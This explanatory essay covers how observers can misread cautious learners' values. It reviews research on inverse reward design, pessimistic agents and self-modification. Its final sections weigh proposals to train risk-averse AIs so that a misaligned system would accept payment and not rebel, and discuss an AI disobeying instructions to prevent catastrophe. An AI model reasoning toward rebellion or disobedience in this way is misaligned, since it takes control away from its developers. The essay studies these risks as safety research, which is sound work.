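Suppose a risk-neutral person learns with an alpha of 0.5 and a beta of 3, and sees only the payoffs of the options she chooses. She repeatedly chooses between a sure payoff and a normally distributed gamble that has a variance of 1 and pays 0.3 more on average. The hot stove effect changes her choices as much as lowering the gamble's average payoff by 0.5 would, so in the long run she chooses the gamble on 1/(1 + exp(−3 × (0.3 − 0.5))) = 35% of trials.

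An observer knows her beta and assumes that she knows the odds. The formula gives:

inferred difference = (1/3) × log(0.354/0.646) = −0.2

The observer concludes that the gamble is worth 0.2 less to her than the sure payoff. She doesn't mind variance, but if the observer also has a record showing that the gamble pays 0.3 more on average, the obvious explanation is that she dislikes risk and would give up 0.5 to avoid this much variance.

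An assistant that acts on this inference always takes the sure payoff for her and loses 0.3 per decision. She would do better alone, losing 0.19 per decision on average, because she would mistakenly take the sure payoff on only 65% of trials.

The loss can grow if the assistant applies the supposed dislike of risk to other choices. Suppose it must choose for her between a sure payoff and a gamble that pays 1.6 more on average, with a variance of 4. The assistant subtracts 0.5 per unit of variance, or 2 in total, from the gamble's average payoff. It therefore rejects the gamble, and she receives 1.6 less on average.

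Watching more choices makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer, because the learner still gambles 35% of the time in the long run. The order of her choices is more informative. She gambles 64% of the time immediately after a gamble but only 20% of the time after taking the sure payoff, because she tends to take the sure payoff when her estimate of the gamble is low. Someone who knew the odds and disliked variance would gamble 35% of the time in both cases. But a habit of repeating the last choice would produce a similar pattern.

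### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

A natural remedy is to infer a person's errors along with her values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that nobody can do this from behaviour alone. They represent her values as a reward function and call whatever turns it into behaviour her planner, which includes her reasoning, her biases and the gaps in her knowledge. The observer sees only her behaviour, and many combinations of planner and reward function produce the same behaviour.

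The learner's 35% has at least five explanations:

| Explanation | Value of the gamble to her, relative to the sure payoff | Better option for her |
|---|---|---|
| She knows the odds, and the gamble pays 0.2 less on average | −0.2 | Sure payoff |
| She knows the odds, and the gamble pays 0.3 more, but she dislikes variance | −0.2 | Sure payoff |
| She is risk-neutral and learns from her own payoffs | +0.3 | Gamble |
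| She knows the odds but tends to choose what she values less (a beta of −3) | +0.2 | Gamble |
| She gambles 35% of the time whatever the gamble is worth | Could be anything | Unknown |

The last row contains the general proof. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour, so the behaviour cannot rule out any reward function.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to learn by watching her. They also apply an earlier result about how badly an agent can do when it knows nothing about the reward function. Suppose an assistant chooses between two actions whose rewards can each lie anywhere from −1 to 1. A wrong choice can lose up to 2. Flipping a coin can still lose 1 on average, and any other way of choosing can lose more. In general,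 no policy can guarantee a loss of less than half the maximum.

Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and argue as follows:

1. A program that describes any planner and reward function can, with a short addition, apply one to the other and print the behaviour. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
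2. A program that describes the behaviour can, with another short addition, produce an absurd explanation. For example, the reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
3. Absurd explanations of this kind are therefore among the shortest.
4. Reversing the sign of every reward, and having the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward function it receives, also takes only a short addition. A sensible explanation is therefore about as simple as one in which the person wants the opposite of what she really wants.

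They also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of these people's values would need to include such details.

This last step is a conjecture, and the first four depend on the additions being short in the programming language used to measure simplicity. But the fourth step, which doesn't rely on the conjecture, is enough to show that an observer can't use simplicity to tell a set of values from its opposite. The argument doesn't establish how much an observer would have to assume to do better. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, and take this as a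 sign that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone.

### Ways to separate errors from values

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they partly define what counts as a mistake. Some are hard to reject, such as the assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want in simple, familiar choices. That assumption rules out the explanation with a beta of −3. We still need an assumption about knowledge to distinguish the learner from the person who dislikes variance.

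One such assumption is that a person's values do not depend on which payoffs she happens to see. An observer who accepts it can vary her feedback:

| What she sees | Risk-neutral learner | Person who knows the odds and dislikes variance |
|---|---|---|
| Her own payoffs only | 35% | 35% |
| Forgone payoffs as well | 64% | 35% |
| The true odds, which she believes | 71% | 35% |

If a learner gambles more after seeing forgone payoffs, and we assume that seeing them didn't change her values, then her earlier caution came at least partly from missing information. Without that assumption, an observer could just as well conclude that she values gambling more when she is well informed. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument therefore still applies to the experiment, but the observer can replace a vague assumption about rationality with a much narrower one.

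The observer can also get evidence by asking the learner, if the question separates her beliefs from her values. If the observer asks whether she likes the gamble, she will probably say no, because her estimate of it is usually low. If the observer asks whether she would accept a gamble with stated odds, her answer doesn't depend on her past luck, as long as she believes the odds. But stated preferences can also be unreliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's accounts of their values changed with the order of the questions, and some people changed their minds about a rational choice after hearing an argument.

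An observer can also model ignorance explicitly. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this in papers that include *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They used Bayesian inference to estimate a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. They also showed that assuming noisy rationality can fail when someone repeats the same mistake, because the observer takes each repetition as further evidence of a preference.

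Suppose a gamble pays +1 or −1, and an observer thinks its chance of winning is equally likely to be 60% or 40%. A risk-neutral person tries the gamble once, then takes a guaranteed 0 instead the next ten times.

If the observer assumes that she knows the odds and has a beta of 3, each refusal is 1.8 times as likely if the gamble is bad as if it is good. Her one gamble cancels one refusal, and the other nine make the odds about 220 to 1 that the gamble is bad. Suppose the observer instead knows that she starts by gambling and quits once her losses outnumber her wins. Then she must have lost the first time, which is 1.5 times as likely if the gamble is bad, so the odds are only 3 to 2. The ten refusals don't change these odds, because after that loss she would have refused whether the gamble was good or bad.

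The second observer can do this only because it knows her learning rule. In practice, an observer has to guess the rule, so it matters how much harm a wrong guess does.

### How accurate does the model of the person need to be?

Researchers disagree about how worrying an imperfect model of behaviour is. Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove a similar result for choices from a continuous range, such as how hard to press a pedal, but consider it unlikely to matter in practice.

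Their proof uses a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except in a tiny interval around each action the observer sees. In their example, if she has a particular kind of reward function, actions in that interval have a billion times the weight the model assigns them. The interval is so narrow that the model's overall error is small, but the observed action is then strong evidence for a reward function that is unlikely under the model. A real person would have no reason to deviate from the model exactly where the observer has data.

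Hong and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result. They measure the model's error by the relative entropy of the person's true choices from the predicted ones, averaged over the situations she meets. If the choice probabilities are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, with a constant c, then:

expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

Log-concavity roughly means that raising the reward of an option can't make a person first less and then more likely to choose something else. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never lead her to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

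They tested the prediction in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. Some simulated players misunderstood the physics, and others had stopped training early and still played poorly. The researchers also collected games from ten people, who tended to crash because they did not allow properly for gravity. In every case, the inferred rewards became more accurate as the model of the player improved. The players that stopped training early are a limited test of learning because each one's skill stayed fixed while the observer watched.

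The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate describe how small errors in the observer's model can have large effects, and Hong and colleagues describe conditions under which the effects are small. In the misread-learner example, the observer's model is badly wrong. It predicts that someone who gains 0.3 from the gamble will choose it 71% of the time, but the learner chooses it 35% of the time. With an error this large, the bound does not ensure that the inferred values are close to her true ones.

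*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes two ways to reduce such errors. Researchers can add known biases to the model by hand or try to learn the model of behaviour from data. Adding biases by hand may work even if the details are somewhat wrong. An observer who knows that the person is a risk-neutral learner can add the penalty for variance back to the inferred value. With the correct alpha of 0.5, this gives −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, the gamble's true advantage. An observer who guesses an alpha of 0.3 would estimate the advantage at 0.06, and one who guesses 0.8 would estimate it at 0.8. Both estimates are poor but still lead to the right choice. The observer recommends the wrong option only if its guess is below about 0.24.

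Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including random errors, short-sightedness and excessive optimism, and had an observer infer their rewards from their behaviour. When the observer wrongly assumed noisy rationality, its conclusions could be worse than its initial beliefs. In many cases, an observer that knew the kind of irrationality did much better, even if it was wrong about the strength.

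Their more surprising result is that irrational behaviour can reveal more about a person's values than rational behaviour, if the observer understands the irrationality. Every kind of irrationality they tested had this effect at some strength, except one based on prospect theory, in which people weigh losses and gains differently. In a simulated driving task, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way whatever their values, so the observer learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and watching them removed about half of the observer's uncertainty about their values.

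An exact maximiser choosing between a gamble and a sure payoff always takes the gamble, whether it is worth 0.3 more or 1 more, so an observer can't tell from its choices how large the difference is. The learner in the example would take the gamble 35% of the time in the first case and 82% in the second, and an observer who knew her alpha and beta could work out both differences from these rates. Her limits harm the inference only when the observer doesn't know about them.

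### Inferring the values of people who are still learning

The learner in the example knew how much she valued each payoff, but people often have to discover this too, as in Simon's example of the cheese. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning what she values. In their example, the user of a film recommendation system tries various genres before she finds out that she likes thrillers most.

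The first case is a learner whose average loss per trial shrinks to zero. An observer can do nearly as well as this learner by assuming that her latest choice is her favourite, but can't recover the rest of her preferences. If she always chooses the same film, she may love it and hate the others, or she may like them all equally.

The inference can also fail when two options have the same mean, because such a learner can still settle on the sure one, as epsilon-greedy does. An observer would infer a strong preference even though the learner is indifferent. Acting on that inference would do no harm in that choice, but the assistant might wrongly apply the same caution to other choices.

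Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider softmax learners whose estimates converge to the true values. An observer can recover these learners' full set of preferences, up to a constant, by applying the softmax formula to the share of times the learner has chosen each option. The same calculation gave −0.2 for the misread learner, and it fails for her because her estimates never settle. The theorem also assumes that an option gives the same reward every time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave random rewards and more realistic limits on human rationality to future work.

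In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), a person requests an option on each trial, and a robot decides whether to provide that option or another. The person sees the resulting payoff, but the robot sees only her requests. Because the robot chooses which option she gets, it can change what she learns as well as observe her.

If a person already knows which option is best and makes only random mistakes, a robot assisting her can provide whatever she has requested most often, and its expected total loss stays bounded however long they continue. The same strategy can fail permanently if she is a greedy learner, who always requests the option that looks best so far. Suppose she starts with a gamble that pays +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, and the alternative is a sure 0. If she loses, she requests the sure 0 next. The robot has now received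 one request for each option, and if it breaks ties by following the latest, it provides the sure 0. She learns nothing new about the gamble, so she keeps requesting the sure 0, and the pair never returns to the gamble. With this tie-breaking rule, 40% of pairs get stuck after the first trial.

A robot that knows she is learning can avoid this trap by occasionally giving her each option, whatever she requests. If it does this less and less often but never stops, her averages for every option eventually become accurate, and the robot can identify the best option from her requests. This works as long as she asks most often for the option with the highest average so far.

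Chan and colleagues tested trained robots with simulated people who chose among four options over 50 trials. Each option paid 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. The table shows how much each robot changed the person's total payoff:

| How the person learns | Robot knows her learning rule | Robot assumes she knows the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
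| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favouring uncertain options (upper-credible limit) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The robot that ignored learning made four of the five kinds of people worse off than they would have been alone. The last row shows a loss even with the correct model, because the Gittins index left little room for improvement and the robot's training was only approximate.

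The people who benefited most from the robot's help followed win-stay, lose-shift, which is a poor rule for learning. But it lets the robot infer the last payoff exactly, since a repeated request means the payoff was 1 and a new request means it was 0. A robot that has a model of the rule can therefore choose almost as well as the best learner working alone.

In another version, the robot decided on each trial whether to choose for the person or let her choose. When it knew that she was learning, it first tried the options for her, then watched what she chose, and finally gave her the option that seemed best. When it assumed she already knew what she liked, it skipped trying the options for her.

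The results come from simple simulated people whose rules the robot could know exactly. A robot that assumed the wrong learning rule for the person sometimes did more harm than good, but this was usually still better than assuming that the person did not learn.

### Is learned caution an error or a value?

An assistant that can trace a person's caution to bad luck still has to decide what to do about it. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, simulated a robot that treats caution as a bias to remove. Their simulated person gave extra weight to losses and misjudged probabilities, and the robot knew the exact form of these distortions. It inferred her distorted values from her choices, reversed the distortion, and chose for her. The average total payoffs over 300 trials were:

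| Chooser | Risky option better | Safe option better |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted learner | 100.4 | 155.9 |
| Person alone | 82.0 | 161.4 |
| Person with robot | 84.1 | 159.2 |

The robot closed about 12% of the gap to the undistorted learner when the risky option was better, but the improvement was not quite statistically significant. When the safe option was better, the robot significantly reduced her payoff. Her caution had been useful there, presumably because the undistorted learner spent more trials exploring the worse option.

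Koller and colleagues judge success by total payoff, so they assume that all caution is error. If the person really minded a loss twice as much as she enjoyed an equal gain, the robot would be overriding her values even when it raised her payoff.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes between aligning an AI system with a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. These differ for the misread learner. Her choices reveal a preference for the sure payoff, but if her ideal preferences are those she would have with full information, they favour the gamble. Gabriel also argues that we can't work out what we ought to do just by studying what people choose or believe, because they could be mistaken.

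Considering what the learner would choose with full information is a good way to test whether her caution is an error. Her caution depends on a false belief about an average, and she would give it up if she knew the truth, so it is an error by her own standards. Some other cases are harder to judge.

A learner whose learning rate is higher for bad surprises than for good ones can place exactly the same value on a gamble as someone who knows the odds but gives extra weight to disappointments. This remains true even if she sees the payoffs of the options she didn't choose. Telling both people the odds could help an observer tell them apart, because the learner might then value the gamble at its mean. But if she still felt uneasy about it, the observer would have to decide whether the unease was left over from her old estimate or reflected something she had come to care about.

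Experience can also teach people about themselves. The people who became cautious after investing through a simulated crash may have overreacted to information that a graph conveyed just as well. Or they may have learned how much they disliked losing money, which they could not have learned from a graph. In that case, correcting their caution would discard accurate knowledge of their own values.

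People can also build their lives around learned caution. Someone who gave up on risky work after one failure may have chosen a steady career, and a home and friends that suit it. Risky work might have served her better at the start, but that doesn't mean she should switch now, because her options and what she cares about may have changed.

When an assistant can't tell which case it faces, informing the person is usually safer than overriding her. It could show her the payoffs she has missed and let her choose, and a risk-neutral learner would then gamble 64% of the time instead of 35%. But the sample it shows her must be fair. If it showed her only winning gambles, she could err just as badly by taking too many risks, and her new choices would seem to confirm that she likes risk.

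### Averaging over people with different histories

Combining many people's choices doesn't solve the problem, because their good and bad luck don't cancel. Among the gamblers who quit once their losses outnumber their wins, two thirds end up taking the sure 0 when the winning chance is 0.6, even though the gamble is worth 0.2 more to each of them. An observer who assumes that the gamblers know the odds and have a beta of 3 infers that the gamble is worth log(0.5)/3, or −0.23.

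Studying each person separately doesn't help either. The observer would conclude that a large group dislikes the gamble and a smaller group likes it, although they all have the same values. An assistant that adapted to each person would keep two thirds of them on the worse option.

Combining payoffs works much better. If the observer adds up everyone's payoffs from the gamble and divides by the total number of times they gambled, the answer will be close to the true mean of 0.2. This holds even though people quit after losing, because each gamble has the same odds whatever happened before it. The observer can then tell everyone what the gamble is worth.

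This advice would be wrong for a population in which a third of people actually like the gamble and two thirds dislike it. Their choices could look the same, but each person would already have the option that suits her. Neither the average choice nor a list of individual choices shows the difference between these populations.

Averaging people's choices can also give the wrong average value when they know the odds but differ in taste. Suppose two people each have a beta of 3. One values the gamble at 1 more than the sure payoff and chooses it 95% of the time, and the other is indifferent and chooses it half the time. Together they choose the gamble 73% of the time, which implies that they value it at 0.33 more than the sure payoff, although the true average is 0.5.

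Training language models on human preferences raises the same problem on a large scale. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe this training as similar in spirit to inverse reinforcement learning. Developers typically ask many people which of two answers they prefer, then fit a single reward model to the comparisons with a softmax rule. Raters see both answers, so they are better informed than a gambler who sees only her own payoffs. But they usually don't see what would happen if someone followed each answer, so they have to judge this from experience.

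Suppose most raters once lost a day's work to an ambitious code change, and now prefer cautious suggestions even where ambitious ones do better on average. A reward model fitted to their judgements would score cautious suggestions higher. A language model trained with it would rarely suggest ambitious changes, so its users would have few chances to find out how well these work. The size of this effect depends on how far raters' judgements reflect their own luck. A developer could measure that influence by randomly assigning raters different but equally genuine samples of past outcomes to see before they compare answers.

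Even if an observer could correct perfectly for luck, people would still disagree about what matters. Hong and colleagues point out that reward learning doesn't specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values. Gabriel asks whether the data should include everyone's behaviour or leave out people who are clearly unethical. An observer has to answer these questions before it can say what an average ought to represent.

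## Should an AI system be cautious because it knows its objective imperfectly?

An AI system will make mistakes whether it infers what people want or follows an objective its designers wrote down. It therefore has good reason to distrust its highest estimates and to ask questions. Whether it should also avoid risk depends on what it could lose, what it treats as the safe default, and whether anyone can correct it.

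### The optimiser's curse

An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate will overestimate that option on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example with three options that are all truly worth 0. Each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an agent that trusts it expects 0.85 on average but gets 0.

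The overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move apart, because the agent then usually chooses the best option on its merits. Smith and Winkler (2007) published these figures to correct an error in the original paper, which had put most of them far too low:

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all equally good | 0.85 |
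| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The more options an agent compares, the more the highest estimate tends to overstate the true value. With ten equally good options the highest estimate is 1.54 too high on average, and with a thousand it is 3.24 too high. A planner that scores thousands of plans against an imperfect objective is therefore likely to pick one whose score is high partly because of error.

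The hot stove effect makes a learner too pessimistic about options it avoids, whereas the optimiser's curse makes it too optimistic about the option it chooses. A learner that keeps choosing an overrated option will discover the error and can switch, but an agent that makes one irreversible choice will discover it only when it can no longer choose differently.

The remedy is to correct the estimates. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which pulls each estimate towards the typical value for such options. Suppose true values vary around 0 with a variance of 1. Option A has an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 4, and option B has an estimate of 1 with an error variance of 0.25. The Bayesian agent divides each estimate by one plus its error variance, which gives 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B. It chooses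 B because B has the higher expected payoff, although an observer might call this risk aversion.

### Why uncertainty alone does not make an agent cautious

Once an agent has corrected its estimates, remaining doubt about its objective need not change what it does. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that maximising expected reward over many possible reward functions is the same as maximising the average of those functions.

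Suppose a robot comes to unfamiliar ground. It thinks there is a 90% chance that its designer would value crossing at +1 and a 10% chance that she would value it at −5. Going round is worth 0. The expected value of crossing is 0.4, so a risk-neutral robot crosses.

If the robot can ask the designer first, and asking subtracts 0.1 from the value of the outcome, it expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.8 from asking, so it asks. Uncertainty about the objective therefore gives even an agent that doesn't dislike risk a reason to ask. If nobody can answer, the robot will refuse to cross only if it gives the bad case a weight greater than that case's probability.

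### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward function that a designer writes as evidence about what she wants. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava because there is none where she tests the robot. Their method has four steps:

1. Alice writes a reward function, which puts a weight on each feature of the terrain.
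2. The robot assumes that she was more likely to write a function if the resulting behaviour in the training environment would have served her true objective well.
3. It uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each possible true reward function is, given the one she wrote.
4. It draws a sample of these functions and plans the route that does best under the worst of them.

The second step is a softmax rule, in which beta measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. If w is a possible set of true weights and φ is the average amount of each feature that the robot meets in training, then:

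probability of w ∝ prior(w) × exp(beta × w · φ) / Z(w)

Here Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward function Alice could have written. No route in training crosses lava, so the weight on lava is always multiplied by zero and drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot learns nothing about the lava weight from training. The sample will usually include functions that penalise lava heavily, so the robot goes round it.

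The researchers tested this in small grid worlds where 5% of the squares in the test maps were lava. Robots that took the written reward literally often walked into the lava. Inverse reward design reliably avoided it when the robot had a separate label for each kind of terrain, and also worked well when the robot had only 50 noisy measurements of each square and no label for lava. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, and the robot had to infer Alice's aims from routes planned on those labels. The labels are not a weighted sum of the measurements, so it was harder to find a reward function that fitted the routes and to estimate its uncertainty.

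These results depend on the assumptions that the reward is a weighted sum of features, that the prior includes a reward close to the true one, and that the designer's errors follow a simple pattern. The method also requires solving a planning problem repeatedly, which is hard outside small worlds.

### What counts as the safe default?

Planning for the worst case requires a reference point. Suppose a robot can take a field or a road and has two candidate reward functions. The first gives the field 8 and the road 2, and the second gives the field 3 and the road 4. The robot measures each route against a reference and picks the one with the better worst case:

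| Reference | Field, worst case | Road, worst case | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 2 | Field |
| The road | −1 | 0 | Road |
| The field | 0 | −6 | Field |

If the road is the reference, the robot will leave it only for a route that is better under every reward function. Risk-neutral planning avoids this problem because the field is better by 2.5 on average, whichever reference is used.

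Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three references: the robot's starting position, which makes a very uncertain robot stay where it is; the mix of terrain it would have met in training; and one based on all the available routes. The training mix worked best. They attribute this to the test maps being similar to the training maps, and they expect the right choice to vary between situations. For example, staying still is a sensible default for a robot in a field but not for a car on a motorway.

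### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

The robot in the lava example knows how the world works but not what its designer values. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that observes its rewards but is unsure how the world produces them. It also has a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent:

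1. updates its beliefs about the world and about how the mentor behaves
2. keeps the most probable models of the world until they cover a fixed share of its belief, such as 95%
3. finds the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest
4. draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and works out how well that mentor would do in that world
5. lets the mentor act if this value beats its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is zero.

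Suppose a familiar route is worth 0.6 under every model. The agent has three models with probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, under which a new route is worth 0.9, 0.5 and 0:

| Share of belief to cover | Models kept | New route, worst case | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.9 | New route |
| 95% | 2 | 0.5 | Familiar route |
| 99% | 3 | 0 | Familiar route |

The new route is worth 0.72 on average, so a risk-neutral agent would take it.

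Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls towards zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. Designers don't have to know what the event is or be able to describe it.

The proof imagines a twin of the true model. The twin makes the same predictions until the event happens, and after that it predicts a reward of zero forever. As long as the event has not happened, no evidence can count against the twin without counting equally against the truth. If the agent keeps the twin among its models, the worst case for causing the event is zero, so it does something else or asks the mentor. The chance that this protection ever fails is at most:

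(1 − share of belief covered) / (prior probability of the twin)

If the prior probability of the twin is one in a million, an agent that covers 95% of its belief gets no guarantee from this bound. To bring the risk down to 1%, it must cover all but one hundred-millionth of its belief. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long time first, so that the true model and its twin start with much higher probabilities.

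The proofs assume that the agent's models include the true world and the mentor's true policy. The performance results describe only what happens eventually, without limiting how long it takes, and the agent requires too much computation to run except with very simple sets of models. The mentor also has to be safe, because the guarantee doesn't cover events that the mentor causes.

### Caution that prevents learning

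A cautious agent may never learn that something it avoids is good. In the two-route example, every model predicts 0.6 for the familiar route, so taking it again leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged. If the mentor never takes the new route either, the 95% agent will avoid it forever and give up 0.12 per trip by its own estimate. By contrast, a softmax learner subject to the hot stove effect will eventually try the gamble again.

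Cohen and Hutter give the agent a mentor because pessimism discourages exploration. Their agent can improve on the mentor by choosing more wisely among familiar actions. If the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 0.5, the agent will choose the better action more than half the time. But the theorem about unprecedented events applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a very pessimistic agent would be unlikely to make a discovery by itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava.

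Too much pessimism can defeat its purpose. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which learners that always planned for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good. A designer can reduce the drawbacks of pessimism by having the agent ask about what it avoids, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect to be essential.

### When a bounded agent can rewrite itself

An agent that starts out cautious may not stay cautious if it can modify itself. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that an agent loses nothing from being able to modify itself if it optimises perfectly and judges every future by its present utility function. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that this result does not hold for an agent whose choices are only nearly optimal.

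In their model, the agent chooses both an action and its own policy for the next step. It values a reward t steps into the future at gamma^t times its size, where gamma is below 1. Suppose its initial plan falls short of the best possible plan by at most a small error. A loss that begins at step t counts for only gamma^(t−1) of its size in that initial comparison, so the most the agent can be losing by step t is:

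error / gamma^(t−1)

This limit grows exponentially until it reaches everything the agent could still gain. If gamma is 0.9 and each step is worth at most 1, the future is never worth more than 10. With an initial error of 0.01, the limits are:

| Step | Largest possible loss from that step on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 31 | 0.24 |
| 51 | 1.94 |
| 67 | 10 (everything) |

The agent might therefore adopt a policy that leads to disaster at step 67, because the disaster counts for less than 0.01 when the agent evaluates it from the start.

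Errors in an agent's knowledge don't compound in this way. An agent that optimises perfectly but misjudges the utility of each step by up to 0.01 can lose at most 0.2, however long it runs. Tětek and colleagues find that the loss from errors in its beliefs or discount factor doesn't grow over time either. In this model, self-modification makes an imperfect objective worse only if the agent also optimises imperfectly.

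These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would deteriorate so badly. They assume that the agent can rewrite itself without limit and that no human can correct it. Still, any real agent optimises imperfectly, so its designers can't rely on the 2016 proof as evidence that it will stay cautious.

### Proposals to train risk-averse AI

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes caution as a safeguard in case an AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. It recommends training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources under their own control, such as money and computing power. Developers could then pay a misaligned system to cooperate.

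The proposed utility function is 1 − exp(−0.01w), where w is the system's wealth in dollars. It gives the same attitude to risk as the exponential utility function that matched the hot stove learner's long-run choices. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning enormous resources and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay it x dollars as promised. It cooperates if:

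0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This holds when x is more than 100 × ln(51), or about $393. A risk-neutral AI would want 98% of whatever it could win by rebelling.

Forethought argues that risk aversion is easier to train into an AI than a good set of values, because trainers can calculate the right answer to any gamble and the safeguard could work whatever the AI's other goals are. An AI that is cautious on its own behalf could still take risks on behalf of other people. Hedge funds, for example, use pay to encourage traders who are cautious with their own money to take risks with the fund's.

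The AI also has to be cautious to the right degree. An extremely risk-averse AI would steal $10 with a 99% chance of success rather than accept a 51% chance of $394. Even the recommended degree of caution looks extreme at high stakes. In one test question, an AI with $70,000 must choose between two gambles. The first has a 14% chance of losing all its money and otherwise pays $28,000. The second has a 22% chance of losing it all and otherwise pays $890,000. The target answer is the first gamble, even though its expected gain is about $665,000 lower.

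The most serious objection is that payment deters an AI only while it thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. A system almost sure of winning would rebel anyway, so the scheme might only delay the attempt. Forethought accepts this limit and hopes to use the delay to pay less powerful systems for safety research and for revealing their misalignment. People may be unable to judge that research when they receive it, so Forethought suggests audits and deferred payment.

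A failed early rebellion would at least have given a warning. One reply, in a forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, is that people might dismiss such an attempt as one company's mistake, or never hear of it. Forethought also discusses the danger that a risk-averse AI that cares directly about human welfare might disobey instructions, or do something far worse, to rule out a tiny chance of catastrophe, so it advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare.

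Another approach is to calibrate the AI to the user's attitude to risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* warns that an AI calibrated to a reckless user could become reckless. Calibrating an AI to a cautious user is also a problem, since it may copy caution that she learned from bad luck.

### Does trained caution carry over?

Developers can safely train an AI only on small gambles, but the risk aversion it learns has to hold for enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained the model Qwen3-8B on low-stakes choices and tested it on astronomical ones. Before training, the model chose the safe, cooperative option about 2% of the time. After training, it did so about 70% of the time with the two best methods, both based on worked examples, and 52% and 39% of the time with two others.

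This is a large effect across 98 orders of magnitude, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a safeguard that fails three times in ten is not reliable. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to score written reasoning. It ranked risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives 99.6% of the time, so recognising the right answer seems to be much easier than choosing it.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach a model a general disposition. They wrote a "constitution" of first-person statements about being risk-averse with one's own resources. They then trained a copy of the model without the constitution, using a copy with the constitution in its prompt as the teacher. They used open-ended situations for training and reserved menus of gambles with stated odds for the test.

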